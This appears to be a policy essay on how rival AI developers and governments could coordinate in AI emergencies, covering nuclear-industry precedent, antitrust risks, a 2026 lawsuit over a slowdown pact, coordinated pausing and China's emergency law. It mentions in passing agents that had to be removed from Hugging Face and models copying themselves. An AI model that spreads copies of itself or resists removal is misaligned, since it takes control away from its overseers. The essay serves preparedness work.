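In 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects its members' plants and presses weak performers to improve. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than 100 interviews, Rees credits the institute with a large part in transforming the industry's poor safety practices.

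Competitors might police each other when one company's failure can hurt them all. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public and the government against every plant, so each operator has a selfish reason to worry about the worst-run one. AI developers may be moving into the same position, since OpenAI's incidents led lawmakers to call for limits on the whole industry.

The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement in safety, but federal regulators also changed their rules and organisation between 1979 and 1985. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make nuclear power relatively safe. Because the institute and the federal reforms both followed the same accident, the improvement doesn't show how well self-regulation would have worked alone.

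In this case, the operators' agreement to accept inspection mattered more than personal contacts or shared equipment. The agreement is mainly a precedent for preventing emergencies, but inspectors could also check whether AI developers are ready for one. They could watch a shutdown drill at each company and tell the other companies if it failed.

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors in the United States can't cooperate however they like, because antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of an agreement against its harm to competition. As a rough guide:

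| What AI developers might do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share the wording of an attack or the addresses of the attackers | Low |
| Share safety tests of unreleased models | Moderate, since the results may reveal business plans |
| Agree to delay releases or slow development | High |
| Agree on prices | Very high |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. Congress has already exempted some sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust law. Lawfare suggests using that exemption as a model for AI safety, or having regulators confirm that they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason.

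That fear became more concrete in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that an agreed slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

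Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Their statements are now evidence in a lawsuit. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

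Few people in government seem eager to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

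Clearer guidance may be easier to get than an exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidelines for business collaborations in February 2026. Several antitrust experts discussing the update in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* wanted the agencies to restore safe harbours, which describe cooperation that the agencies would not challenge. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours that cover AI safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

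Antitrust guidance should be enough for most emergencies. A developer can warn its rivals about an attack, or help a victim remove its agents, without agreeing with anyone to slow down. A broad exemption would protect much more than these tasks require, and would make real collusion harder to stop. But even a small legal doubt can delay the response by hours if an engineer has to find a lawyer first. Developers could have their lawyers approve a list of facts that staff may share immediately, such as how an attack works and which systems it has reached.

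### Should developers pause together?

Some emergencies might require developers to do more than exchange warnings. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose this procedure:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. They study the ability and prepare safeguards.
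5. Each developer resumes only after it meets agreed safety conditions.

The pause could rest on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, an auditor who tests all their models, or a law.

If rival developers paused together, a cautious company would not fall behind by stopping. The fear of falling behind affects companies' decisions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Companies do sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI later did, but its pauses lasted only weeks or followed a public scandal.

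If companies agreed to a joint pause, one that was behind might exaggerate a danger to hold back the leader, and any company might secretly carry on. An independent auditor could reduce both problems. Antitrust law is another obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett recognise, because a private agreement to pause is close to the conduct challenged in the September lawsuit. A pause required by law would avoid most of that difficulty.

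Pausing would also help in only some emergencies. It could give people more time to respond if several developers were about to build models with the same dangerous ability. But it wouldn't have helped remove OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face, because the other developers weren't running them.

### Governments as organisers

A government can call rival developers together even if they don't agree on who is in charge. China has the most developed system for this. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, limiting the harm, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues describe a national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. US agencies have postponed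 creating a common severity scale.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to adopt safety frameworks and test their models for catastrophic risks before release. This would mostly strengthen prevention, and they compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They also suggest ways to improve the response, such as having computing providers cut off models that are copying themselves and letting companies call on pre-vetted outside experts.

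There is little evidence yet of how the Chinese system would perform in an AI emergency. In early 2026 regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies, but restricting a program in offices the state controls is much easier than coordinating several developers during an attack. China's part in the Conficker response is a more useful precedent. Once the authorities agreed to help, they quickly blocked the Chinese addresses, but some analysts said that, without checking, they also took over addresses that belonged to other people.

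International plans are at an earlier stage. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Agreed rules on disclosure could help governments warn each other, but developers would still need to know whom to call in an emergency. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, states that coalitions are usually the best way to address AI risks because the risks are global. Agreement among scientists may make a joint response easier to negotiate.

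### Who could call an emergency today?

Any developer can declare an internal emergency and warn the others through the Forum. CISA can bring companies together, as it has for exercises, but its draft playbook covered AI security incidents rather than a general loss of control. No US official appears to be clearly assigned to declare an industry-wide AI emergency. President Trump said in September that he would create an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but Huamani reports that he gave few details.

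Developers haven't publicly agreed how serious an incident must be before they all respond, whether anyone must act on a warning, who would pay, or who would decide that the emergency was over. The list of people to call is also incomplete, because SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among the Forum's members in May 2026. A trick that defeats several companies' safeguards could well work on those developers' models too.
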